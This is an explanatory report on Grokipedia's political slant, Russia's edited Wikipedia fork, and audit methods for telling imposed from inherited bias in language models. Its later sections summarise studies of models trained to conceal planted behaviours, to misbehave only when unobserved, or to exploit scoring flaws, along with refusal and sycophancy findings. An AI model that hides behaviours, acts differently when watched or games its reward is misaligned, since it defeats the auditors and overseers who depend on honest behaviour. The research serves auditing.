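An encyclopedia can use unreliable sources without having a political slant. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) tested for a slant in biographies of Democratic and Republican politicians, from Andrew Jackson to current members of Congress. They compared 1,162 biographies in February 2026 and 1,614 in November.

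The researchers used a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a sentence's author is to support conservatives or liberals. An article's lean is the average probability for conservatives across its sentences minus the average for liberals. For example, Wikipedia reports that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law against most abortions. Grokipedia introduces the same fact with the words "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the probability of a conservative author near zero for Wikipedia's sentence and near one for Grokipedia's.

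In February, 89 percent of Republicans' biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, by 0.126 on average. The average lean of Democrats' biographies differed by only 0.001, because Grok had added language typical of both sides and the additions cancelled out. The results were almost the same in November, so the apparent rewrite in March had not changed the pattern.

Koch and Posztos then looked at 1,022 politicians who had voted in Congress, using a standard score based on their votes that runs from about -1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. They estimated how far each biography moved:

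shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

A positive shift means Grokipedia's version leans further right than Wikipedia's. For a politician at -0.5, the shift is about -0.05, to the left, and for one at 0.5, it is about 0.18, to the right. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia widens the gap between left and right instead of favouring a party, perhaps because the model writes about each politician as that politician's supporters would.

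That explains why Republicans' and Democrats' biographies moved so differently, but the stretching is not symmetrical. In this example, the conservative's biography moves almost four times as far as the liberal's, and the biography of a politician in the exact centre still moves right by 0.067. Only biographies of politicians who score below about -0.3 move left. The comparison measures only the distance between the two encyclopedias, so it cannot show which is closer to neutral.

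The classifier also cannot distinguish an author who takes a side from one who describes a politician's position, as Koch and Posztos acknowledge, and DeWine is in fact a longstanding opponent of abortion. They also don't know whether another company's model would have written similar biographies. If it would, the stretching is a general tendency of language models and not something xAI intended.

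Koch and Posztos found evidence against a simple form of favouritism. They compared 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political group had spent at least $100,000 with 31 in similarly contested races where it had not. The first group's biographies moved right by 0.172 and the second's by 0.156, a difference that could easily be chance. The test rules out a large favour, though with so few politicians it could miss a small one.

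*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* reached a different conclusion about which side benefits. Its researchers had four language models, including Grok, rate whether articles on 1,394 government members were biased for or against their subjects. Across all ratings, the models judged 39 percent of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7 percent of Wikipedia's to be biased, mostly in the politician's favour. Grokipedia was more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and more critical of those from socially liberal parties, whom Wikipedia tended to favour.

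All four models rated Grokipedia as less neutral, though the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings. The amount of bias found varied widely by model, with DeepSeek rating 86.9 percent of articles neutral and Claude only 25 percent. The researchers had based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's policy, but when they removed the definition for a sample of articles, 86 percent of the ratings stayed the same.

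The two studies measured different things, and an article can use more liberal language about a politician while flattering that politician less. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* also scored politicians by their parties' positions, while Koch and Posztos used American politicians' own votes. Neither result supports xAI's presentation of Grokipedia as the more neutral encyclopedia.

### Obscure facts and frequent errors

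In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Bill Adair (2026), who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports finding two Grokipedia articles under his name. One gave him another Bill Adair's career in minor-league baseball. The other was about the right person but contained 32 errors, including seven details that Grok seemed to have invented, such as an award from Manhattan College. It ran to 5,600 words and explained PolitiFact's rating scale eight times, while Wikipedia's article about him had 700 words and no errors.

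Adair still thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn from Grokipedia. It found facts on obscure websites and added context that Wikipedia often lacks. He also thinks Grokipedia can bring balance to articles that need it. He complains that Wikipedia's article about him highlights trivial events and includes no criticism of his work. Triedman and Mantzarlis give another example, an actress whose career Wikipedia covered in one long sentence. Grokipedia had a readable summary with a table of roles.

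Obscure facts and errors matter more in training than they do for a reader. If Grokipedia is the only site that describes a minor official's career, a model trained on it has no other source on that career, whether the description is right or wrong. Some of the errors are political. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta recalls that Grokipedia's first article about her falsely accused her research team of censoring 22 million tweets during the 2020 election, a claim taken from a political opponent.

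### Russia's edited copy of Wikipedia

A government can get an encyclopedia it likes with much less rewriting. Ruwiki, which opened in June 2023, began as a copy of Russian Wikipedia, and its editors then changed it to comply with Russian law. Its founder, Vladimir Medeyko, had directed Wikimedia Russia, which supported Russian Wikipedia.

*Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 1.9 million articles in Ruwiki and Russian Wikipedia. Wikis keep a history of every edit, so the researchers could find the last version of an article that Ruwiki had taken from Wikipedia and see what Ruwiki's editors changed afterward. Grokipedia uses different software, which makes this kind of comparison much harder.

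Ruwiki's editors had changed 33,664 articles, or 1.75 percent. A little under half of those changes affected only formatting, references, pictures or similar elements. Another 0.92 percent of articles were missing or had restricted access. But the changed articles drew 14.2 percent of Russian Wikipedia's page views.

About 44 percent of the changes by Ruwiki's editors concerned Ukrainian territory, international sanctions, or the words used for Russia's 2022 invasion. The editors often added links to Russian government sites and removed links to Ukrainian government and European Union sites. They worked mainly during weekday office hours, which suggests they were more likely paid staff than volunteers. The study did not cover articles the editors wrote from scratch, so it probably understates how much the two encyclopedias differ.

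Ruwiki's founder has announced a plan to train language models on it, so the intention to use the altered text for training is clearer than it is for Grokipedia. Trokhymovych and colleagues do not, however, identify a model trained on Ruwiki. Training on Ruwiki would also help a developer who wanted to hide a slant, because nearly all the articles in a random sample would match Wikipedia.

### From encyclopedia to training data

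Readers can easily confuse the claims that chatbots cite Grokipedia, that public web crawls contain it, and that developers have trained models on it.

DiResta and Robertson report that in March 2026 the marketing company Ahrefs counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had roughly 25 million, or 70 times as many. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports an allegation that ChatGPT has also used Grokipedia without naming it as a source. All of this can happen through retrieval, with no Grokipedia text in the training data. In that case, it would end if the search tools stopped returning Grokipedia's pages.

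Anyone can check whether public web crawls contain Grokipedia, because Common Crawl publishes an index of the addresses it has collected. The comparisons of Grokipedia and Wikipedia were not designed to check this. A developer doesn't need a crawl to get Grokipedia's text, because Triedman and Mantzarlis posted their nearly complete copy on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, so that other researchers could study it.

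In a laboratory experiment, Elbouanani and colleagues trained copies of two Qwen3 models on Grokipedia's political articles, and the copies lost their preference for left-wing users' arguments. Trokhymovych and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Yang and Roberts compared language software trained on Chinese Wikipedia with software trained on Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia that follows the Chinese government's rules. The two versions associated terms such as "democracy" with quite different adjectives.

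Nobody has publicly shown that a named commercial model was trained on Grokipedia. In a Lawfare discussion, DiResta asked whether its text was entering training data, but gave no evidence that it was. xAI is the most likely company to use it, since it owns the text and already trains Grok on text that its models write. Grokipedia was also online for the last eight months of the period when xAI's crawler collected pages for Grok 4.5. But xAI has not published a list of its training sources, so its use of Grokipedia is only a reasonable suspicion.

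### How the text could get past a developer who excludes it

A developer that doesn't want to train on Grokipedia can block its web address, as TildeOpen's team did with sanctioned Russian sites. But copies of its articles on other sites would remain in the training data, as copies of China's scripted news do.

Suppose Grokipedia wrongly describes a senator as the author of a law. A student copies the paragraph into a blog post, a chatbot repeats the claim in an answer that somebody posts on a forum, and a website of machine-written biographies paraphrases it. A crawler that skips Grokipedia still collects all three pages, and the false claim now seems to have three independent sources.

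Grokipedia's content might even reach Wikipedia. According to Mehdizadeh and colleagues, Leung and Strumpf studied 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies and found that people edited a biography more after Grokipedia published its own version, especially if the two versions differed a lot. Those editors may have been borrowing facts from Grokipedia or improving articles that had attracted new readers.

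Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents, offers limited protection against ideological edits. It would remove Grokipedia articles that are nearly identical to Wikipedia's, which are mostly harmless, but keep the political articles that Grok rewrote most heavily, because their wording is different. If Ruwiki's editors changed one sentence about Crimea in a long article, the software may treat the Ruwiki and Wikipedia versions as duplicates and keep only the altered one. A developer can avoid this by setting the software to keep Wikipedia's version of any duplicated article.

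A more thorough method is to search the whole corpus for Grokipedia's wording, as Waight and colleagues did for scripted news, though this would miss paraphrases. The developer would first have to remove the passages that Grokipedia shares with Wikipedia, or the search would flag every site that had copied Wikipedia. The developer would also need a newer copy of Grokipedia than the one on Hugging Face, which dates from October 2025.

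The developer can also adjust the weight of each source, which matters because Grokipedia's articles are so long. At equal weights, its article about Adair would supply eight times as much text as Wikipedia's. If Wikipedia contributes 7 billion tokens and Grokipedia 12 billion, a developer who uses all of Wikipedia three times and samples a tenth of Grokipedia gets 21 billion tokens from Wikipedia and 1.2 billion from Grokipedia. An owner who preferred Grokipedia could reverse those settings without writing any new text.

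## How outsiders can tell deliberate slant from inherited slant

If an owner quietly gives Grokipedia more weight than Wikipedia in training, outsiders can examine little except the finished model's answers. A slant in those answers does not show that anyone intended it, so investigators have to look for patterns that are likely if an owner imposed the slant and unlikely if the model inherited it.

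### Patterns that suggest intention

A sudden change between versions can be a sign of deliberate slant. The web changes slowly, so if two versions released a month apart give opposite answers about a tax, the developer probably changed something. But developers change many things at once, such as filters, raters and model size, so the slant may not be deliberate. The change is more suspicious if answers about cooking and geometry stay the same, or if it follows a public complaint by the owner, as Grok's new answer on political violence did in July 2025.

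A slant that stops sharply at the edge of one subject also suggests intent. A model that has read one-sided news about a protest will probably be somewhat one-sided about similar protests, whereas a deliberate rule can apply to a single name. Frank looked for such boundaries by pairing 32 questions about sensitive Chinese subjects with questions of the same form about Western ones. One pair matched the Tiananmen crackdown with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. The wording ranged from neutral to provocative. Some Chinese models refused even neutral questions about Tiananmen, while Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only harsher wordings, which looks more like general caution.

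This test needs many questions. Frank first screened 46 models with eight questions on each side, so a single reply could move a model's result by 12.5 percentage points. In that screening, Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, appeared to censor Chinese subjects 88 points more often than Western ones. With 32 questions on each side, the gap fell to 9 points. Baidu's Ernie first appeared to censor Western subjects 50 points more often than Chinese ones, but with the larger set it censored Chinese subjects 74 points more often.

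In the larger test, 38 models gave usable results and four had gaps of more than 20 points. Three were Chinese, but the fourth was Amazon's Nova, with a gap of 38 points. Frank suggests that Nova's training data might explain its gap. If so, a model can also inherit a fairly sharp boundary from its training data.

Answers that match an owner's published positions are weak evidence of deliberate slant when many other people hold the same views. A chatbot that favours lower taxes could have learned that view almost anywhere. Stronger evidence would be a chatbot that repeated a turnout figure only Veldonia's ministry uses, or consistently preferred the owner's other companies to their rivals. Even distinctive wording proves little if its source publishes a great deal. American models, for example, can complete official Chinese phrases that nobody is known to have planted in their training data.

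Investigators can also compare a model before and after post-training, but some difference is normal. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) used politicians' social media posts to test the political stances of three pairs of models. After post-training, neutral answers rose from 3.1 to 22.1 percent in Google's Gemma, from zero to 11.4 percent in Llama and from 5.1 to 16.2 percent in Qwen. The researchers suggest that developers were trying to make the models more neutral.

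A developer can also shift a model's politics to one side by accident while post-training it to follow instructions. In the open data that Ceron and colleagues examined, political documents made up about 5.4 percent of pretraining text and 2.5 percent of post-training text. But in one post-training set, 2.27 percent of documents leaned left and only 0.36 percent leaned right.

Differences in internal activity need the same caution. *The Neutral Mask* identified five internal patterns associated with political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden. Some of them appeared before post-training, but none appeared afterwards on any of 84 prompts. The number of distinct patterns of any kind also fell, from 706 to 244, so the loss of the political ones may not reflect deliberate suppression of politics.

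### Keeping the topic and removing the provocation

A model may refuse a political request because of a rule against harmful content or a rule against the subject. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these causes in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* by removing the provocative wording from prompts while keeping their topics.

The researchers wrote 3,600 prompts with the help of a language model. Half came from tweets that Twitter, now X, had removed or withheld in five countries. The rest came from a list of subjects sensitive in China, which the language model adapted to six countries. GPT-4o then extracted each prompt's topics and put them into a fixed question asking whether the model being tested could answer questions about them. For example, a request for arguments for jailing a protest leader would become a question about whether the model can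 discuss the protests. A model that refuses the original prompt only because it is harmful should answer yes.

The researchers tried this on seven models and had GPT-4o sort the replies. A partial refusal is a reply that objects but still gives part of an answer.

| Model | Complete refusals of original prompts | Complete refusals of topic-only questions | Partial refusals of topic-only questions |
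|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 19.1% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.1% | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 38.7% | 4.8% | 16.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.4% | 7.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.5% | 0.9% | 19.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 25.8% | 11.8% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |

Yadav and colleagues count every complete refusal of a topic-only question as censorship and conclude that most of the models censor to some degree. They single out the DeepSeek model and Llama 3.1 8B. The case against Llama is weak because 87 percent of its replies to these questions were irrelevant or nonsensical. The researchers excluded those replies, which raised Llama's censorship rate from 3.5 percent of all replies to 26.7 percent of the remainder.

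The DeepSeek model refused topic-only questions most often. But if partial refusals count too, its total is 18 percent, below Llama 3.3 70B at 21 percent and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, at 31 percent. The model is also a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers, rather than the original R1. Casademunt and colleagues left it out of their own tests because it stated falsehoods much less often than R1 did.

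For two of the smaller models, Yadav and colleagues also tried to erase the concept of politics from the model's internal activity while leaving everything else alone. In this test, a fall in refusals points to political sensitivity, because the request is still harmful and only the politics has been removed. Llama 3.1 8B's refusals fell from 63.1 to 14.9 percent, and OLMo's from 21.0 to 9.4 percent. Nobody is known to have ordered Llama's American developer to avoid politics, so this kind of sensitivity may come from broad safety training. The erasure can also damage a model. Llama Guard 3, which screens text for safety, produced nothing usable afterwards.

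Both tests count refusals, so they would miss a model that answers every question with propaganda, as the newest Qwen models tend to do on sensitive Chinese subjects. An investigator could adapt the first test by asking the model for a short account of each topic and comparing it with other models' accounts.

### Asking the same questions again

Repeating a test under different conditions can rule out some explanations. If a slant disappears with web search turned off, it probably came from the pages the model found or from the way it searches. The investigator should change only one condition at a time, which Convovo's follow-up to its forced-choice election test did not do.

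The investigator should also vary who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models' answers moved to the right for a self-described conservative, and that the models that initially leaned furthest left tended to move furthest. The answers hardly changed for a user who claimed to be a university researcher studying AI, seemingly because the models already respond as if to someone like that. When asked to describe the person behind the questions, they named a researcher, pollster or academic 94 percent of the time.

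An owner trying to persuade the public would presumably want the same slant for everyone, so a slant that shifts to match each user's politics is more likely to be flattery. But a model can both flatter its users and carry an imposed slant.

*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts a statistical test, which Levin and colleagues designed for another purpose, to detect changes in a model's answers over time. The investigator asks a model a few general questions on a topic such as religion, repeating each many times, and does the same at a later date. Software converts the answers into numbers, as in the comparison of Grokipedia with Wikipedia, and measures how similar the averages for the two dates are. It then shuffles the answers to each question between the dates and measures again, thousands of times if necessary. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles produce averages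 as different as the real ones, the model's answers have probably changed.

Kröger and Barkett simulated the passage of time by editing the system prompt. In one experiment, they told models to believe a political conspiracy theory but not mention it, then asked only general political questions. For GPT-4o mini, the test flagged all 62 altered prompts and none of the 38 unaltered ones. Across all their experiments, which included Grok 4 with its real, published prompt, the test was right 95 to 100 percent of the time.

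These figures apply only to changes in the prompt. A retrained model would probably set off the test too, but so would a harmless update, since Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a prompt could. Someone who ran the test every week for a year at the 5 percent threshold would also expect two or three false alarms from an unchanged model. An alarm is therefore a reason to read the answers and see which way they moved.

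### Comparing models from the inside

Researchers who have a model's weights can look for differences that questioning the model did not reveal. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the same text through both models and trained a program called a crosscoder to break the models' internal activity into features, which are recurring patterns that often correspond to a subject or an attitude. Their crosscoder reserves some features for each model and lets the two share the rest.

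One of the features reserved for Qwen concerned agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen, but it wrote propaganda when the researchers strengthened this feature and gave a more truthful answer when they weakened it. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, and strengthening it turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority. Each feature had almost no effect on the other model.

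Most of the features reserved for one model did not reflect a meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers tested those that looked worrying, and earlier work had led them to expect the political ones. The method can also find unexpected features, such as one that makes OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B refuse to reproduce copyrighted text. But the results vary between runs, so a political feature missing from one run may still exist. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs, American exceptionalism in four, and narrower features about Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending in only two or three.

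Jiralerspong and Bricken do not say whether the features they found came from deliberate training or from the data. Llama could easily have absorbed American exceptionalism from American writing, and nobody is known to have asked Meta for it. Inside the model, it still looks much like Qwen's slant toward the Chinese Communist Party. Comparing one model before and after post-training would reveal more about what a developer added, but the method had trouble with such comparisons in early experiments.

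If outsiders can inspect a model's internal activity from both before and after extra training, a simple method can often reveal the theme of that training, provided it was narrow. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that researchers had trained on a single theme each, such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking. They fed unrelated web text to each model and to the version before the extra training, then averaged the difference in internal activity over the first five tokens. When they translated this difference into words, the words often revealed the theme. When they added an exaggerated version of the difference to the model's activity, the model wrote text much like its training data, even when asked for a joke about a barista.

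An AI agent that had these results and could ask five questions identified the general theme in 91 percent of the models. An agent without the results identified it in 39 percent, even with 50 questions. The first agent got the details mostly right for 30 percent of the models, and the second did so for 1 percent.

An owner could defeat this method fairly easily. When Minder and colleagues mixed the training documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages, no agent could reliably name the theme. The kind of broad training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot left few or no traces. The method might therefore expose an owner who fine-tuned a finished model on slanted articles, but probably not one who spread the same articles through pretraining, as Musk's plan for Grok would have done.

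Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test for hidden behaviours by training the model further. The investigator guesses what hidden behaviour a model might have, then trains it briefly on blatant examples of that behaviour while allowing only a small share of its parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up faster than one learning it from scratch.

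Kane and colleagues tried this on five models that behaved badly only when the prompt suggested that nobody was watching. Ten methods of eliciting the behaviour failed to distinguish these models from their harmless counterparts, but the brief training distinguished all five. It also identified seven models built by other researchers, including one with a hidden scepticism about AI regulation, even though the training examples only resembled the hidden behaviour. The team had chosen those seven partly because their behaviour was clear, and has not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

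An investigator who suspects a political slant could train two similar models on a few hundred articles praising an owner and see which one learns to praise the owner sooner. A difference would show an existing tendency but not who put it there. One study using this method also detected Gemma's tendency to express distress in long conversations, which Google presumably did not want.

### Blind trials with planted behaviours

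Researchers can test auditors by planting a behaviour in a model without telling them what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 trial by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the way it was scored. Trials like this are hard to repeat with human auditors, because people who know the answer can't take part again.

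Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent to audit models. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and scepticism about AI regulation. Some copies learned a behaviour from 40,000 documents describing it, and others from example conversations. The researchers then trained each copy, in one of two ways, not to admit what it was hiding, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses each time. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if any guess was right.

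The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent by having the target model continue many different pieces of plain text outside the chat format. Tools that examined its internal activity did less well.

How a model learned its behaviour mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time with the easiest group, models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded 22.2 percent of the time with the hardest group, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training. At least against these tools, an owner could hide a slant better with example conversations than with documents.

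The scepticism about regulation was hard to find because it appeared only when someone mentioned specific legislation. In the easiest group, the agent found it in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, in eight with a tool that lists internal features, and in 15 with the best text-based tools. A general political questionnaire could easily miss a slant this narrow.

These success rates probably do not carry over to real cases. The auditors knew there was something to find, and wrong guesses did not count against them as long as one of the ten was right. The rates therefore do not measure how often an auditor would accuse an innocent developer. False accusations are a real danger, since one tool, meant to make models more honest, often led them to report faults they did not have.

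Planted behaviours also come from narrow training at the end, which may make them easier to find than a slant spread through a whole corpus. They may also be harder to find because the models are trained not to confess, which many owners would not bother to do. Casademunt and colleagues avoided these differences by studying real Chinese models. But outsiders don't have the developers' records for those models, so they cannot check whether a conclusion about intention is correct.

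Neither trial asked auditors to distinguish an imposed slant from an inherited one. A trial that did would need two groups of models that give similar political answers. Researchers would train one group on articles written to be slanted and the other on newspapers that happened to be one-sided. They would then score auditors on how often they assigned a model to the correct group, and record how often they mistook an inherited slant for a deliberate one.

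### Combining several clues

No single clue is decisive, so an investigator has to combine them, and can use Bayes' rule to do so. Before looking at the clues, the investigator estimates the odds that someone imposed the slant. The investigator then multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio for each clue, which is the probability of seeing the clue if the slant was imposed divided by the probability of seeing it if the slant was inherited.

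Suppose a Veldonian company's chatbot begins to describe the last election as orderly. All the numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from any study. Before examining the model, an investigator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that someone imposed the slant, which is odds of 1 to 4. The investigator then observes three things:

| Observation | Probability if imposed | Probability if inherited | Likelihood ratio |
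|---|---|---|---|
| The answers change abruptly between two versions | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Only answers about Veldonian elections change | 50% | 12.5% | 4 |
| The new answers match the ministry's statements | 60% | 30% | 2 |

If the observations are independent, the calculation is:

odds = 1/4 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 6

Odds of 6 to 1 are a probability of 6/7, or about 86 percent.

But the observations are probably not independent. Suppose the company bought an archive of Veldonian newspapers only to improve the chatbot's grammar. That one purchase could make the answers change abruptly, confine the change to Veldonia and bring the answers into line with the ministry, whose statements the newspapers print. Once the investigator has seen the abrupt change, the other two observations are less surprising, even if nobody intended a slant.

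The investigator should therefore ask how probable each observation is given the ones before it. Say that, after an abrupt change, the chance that it affects only Veldonian elections is 60 percent if the slant was imposed and 40 percent if it was inherited, a ratio of 1.5. Given both of those observations, the chance that the answers match the ministry's is 75 percent if imposed and 60 percent if inherited, a ratio of 1.25. Then:

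odds = 1/4 × 3 × 1.5 × 1.25 ≈ 1.41

That is a probability of about 58 percent, only slightly better than even. Treating the clues as independent had led to a fairly confident accusation.

The prior matters just as much. If it is 5 percent instead of 20, the same dependent clues raise the probability to only 23 percent. If it is 60 percent, perhaps because the ministry had publicly ordered companies to defend the election, they raise it to 89 percent. Documents such as China's regulations or Musk's posts are so useful because they help set the prior, but an investigator who uses an announcement this way must not count it again as a clue.

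The calculation also covers only whether someone intended the slant, not whether it came from the training text or the system prompt.

### What disclosure would add

Most of the leading American models are closed, so outsiders cannot compare their internal activity or retrain copies of them. They can still learn a good deal by questioning the models. The most successful tool in *AuditBench* did not need the weights, but it had to bypass the chat format, which many commercial services do not allow. Kane and colleagues suggest that their method could work through the fine-tuning interfaces some companies offer, if those companies let customers limit how many parameters change.

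Changes in a model's slant would be much easier to investigate if companies kept each version available under a fixed name and said when the public chatbot switched to it. An investigator could then put the same questions to the old and new versions on the same day, which would separate a change in the model from a change in the news, the search results or the prompt. Without fixed versions, an investigator who did not save answers before a suspected change has nothing to compare with the new ones.

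Published prompts would make it easier to rule out the simplest way of imposing a slant, which is to write it into the prompt. xAI publishes Grok 4's prompt, but it never published the altered one behind the "white genocide" replies, so Kröger and Barkett could not use it in their tests. Outsiders could also verify a published prompt, using the statistical test Levin and colleagues built to check whether a service was using a particular prompt. An investigator could run a model with the published prompt through the developer interface and compare its answers with the public chatbot's. The comparison would work only if the company offered the same model in both places and added no hidden text of its own.

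Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission's template for the summary, from July 2025, covers large public datasets, licensed data, users' data and synthetic data. For crawled web pages, most companies are to list the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of text collected. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Act lets the Commission enforce the duty from August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

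A list of domains could show that a developer collected a lot from a ministry's website, but not that it collected copies of the ministry's articles from other sites. The template also does not require companies to say how many times they repeated each source or what their filters removed. xAI's summary for Grok 4.5 could leave out the instructions used to generate its synthetic data. An owner could meet every requirement and still train mainly on a slanted encyclopedia.

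To detect an imposed slant, outsiders would need to know how heavily each source was weighted, the rules for removing text and the instructions for writing synthetic data, with a dated record of changes to each. An investigator could then check whether a political shift in the model's answers followed a political change in the data. Showing that one caused the other would still take a training experiment. For a closed model, the company would have to run that experiment or let an outside auditor do it.
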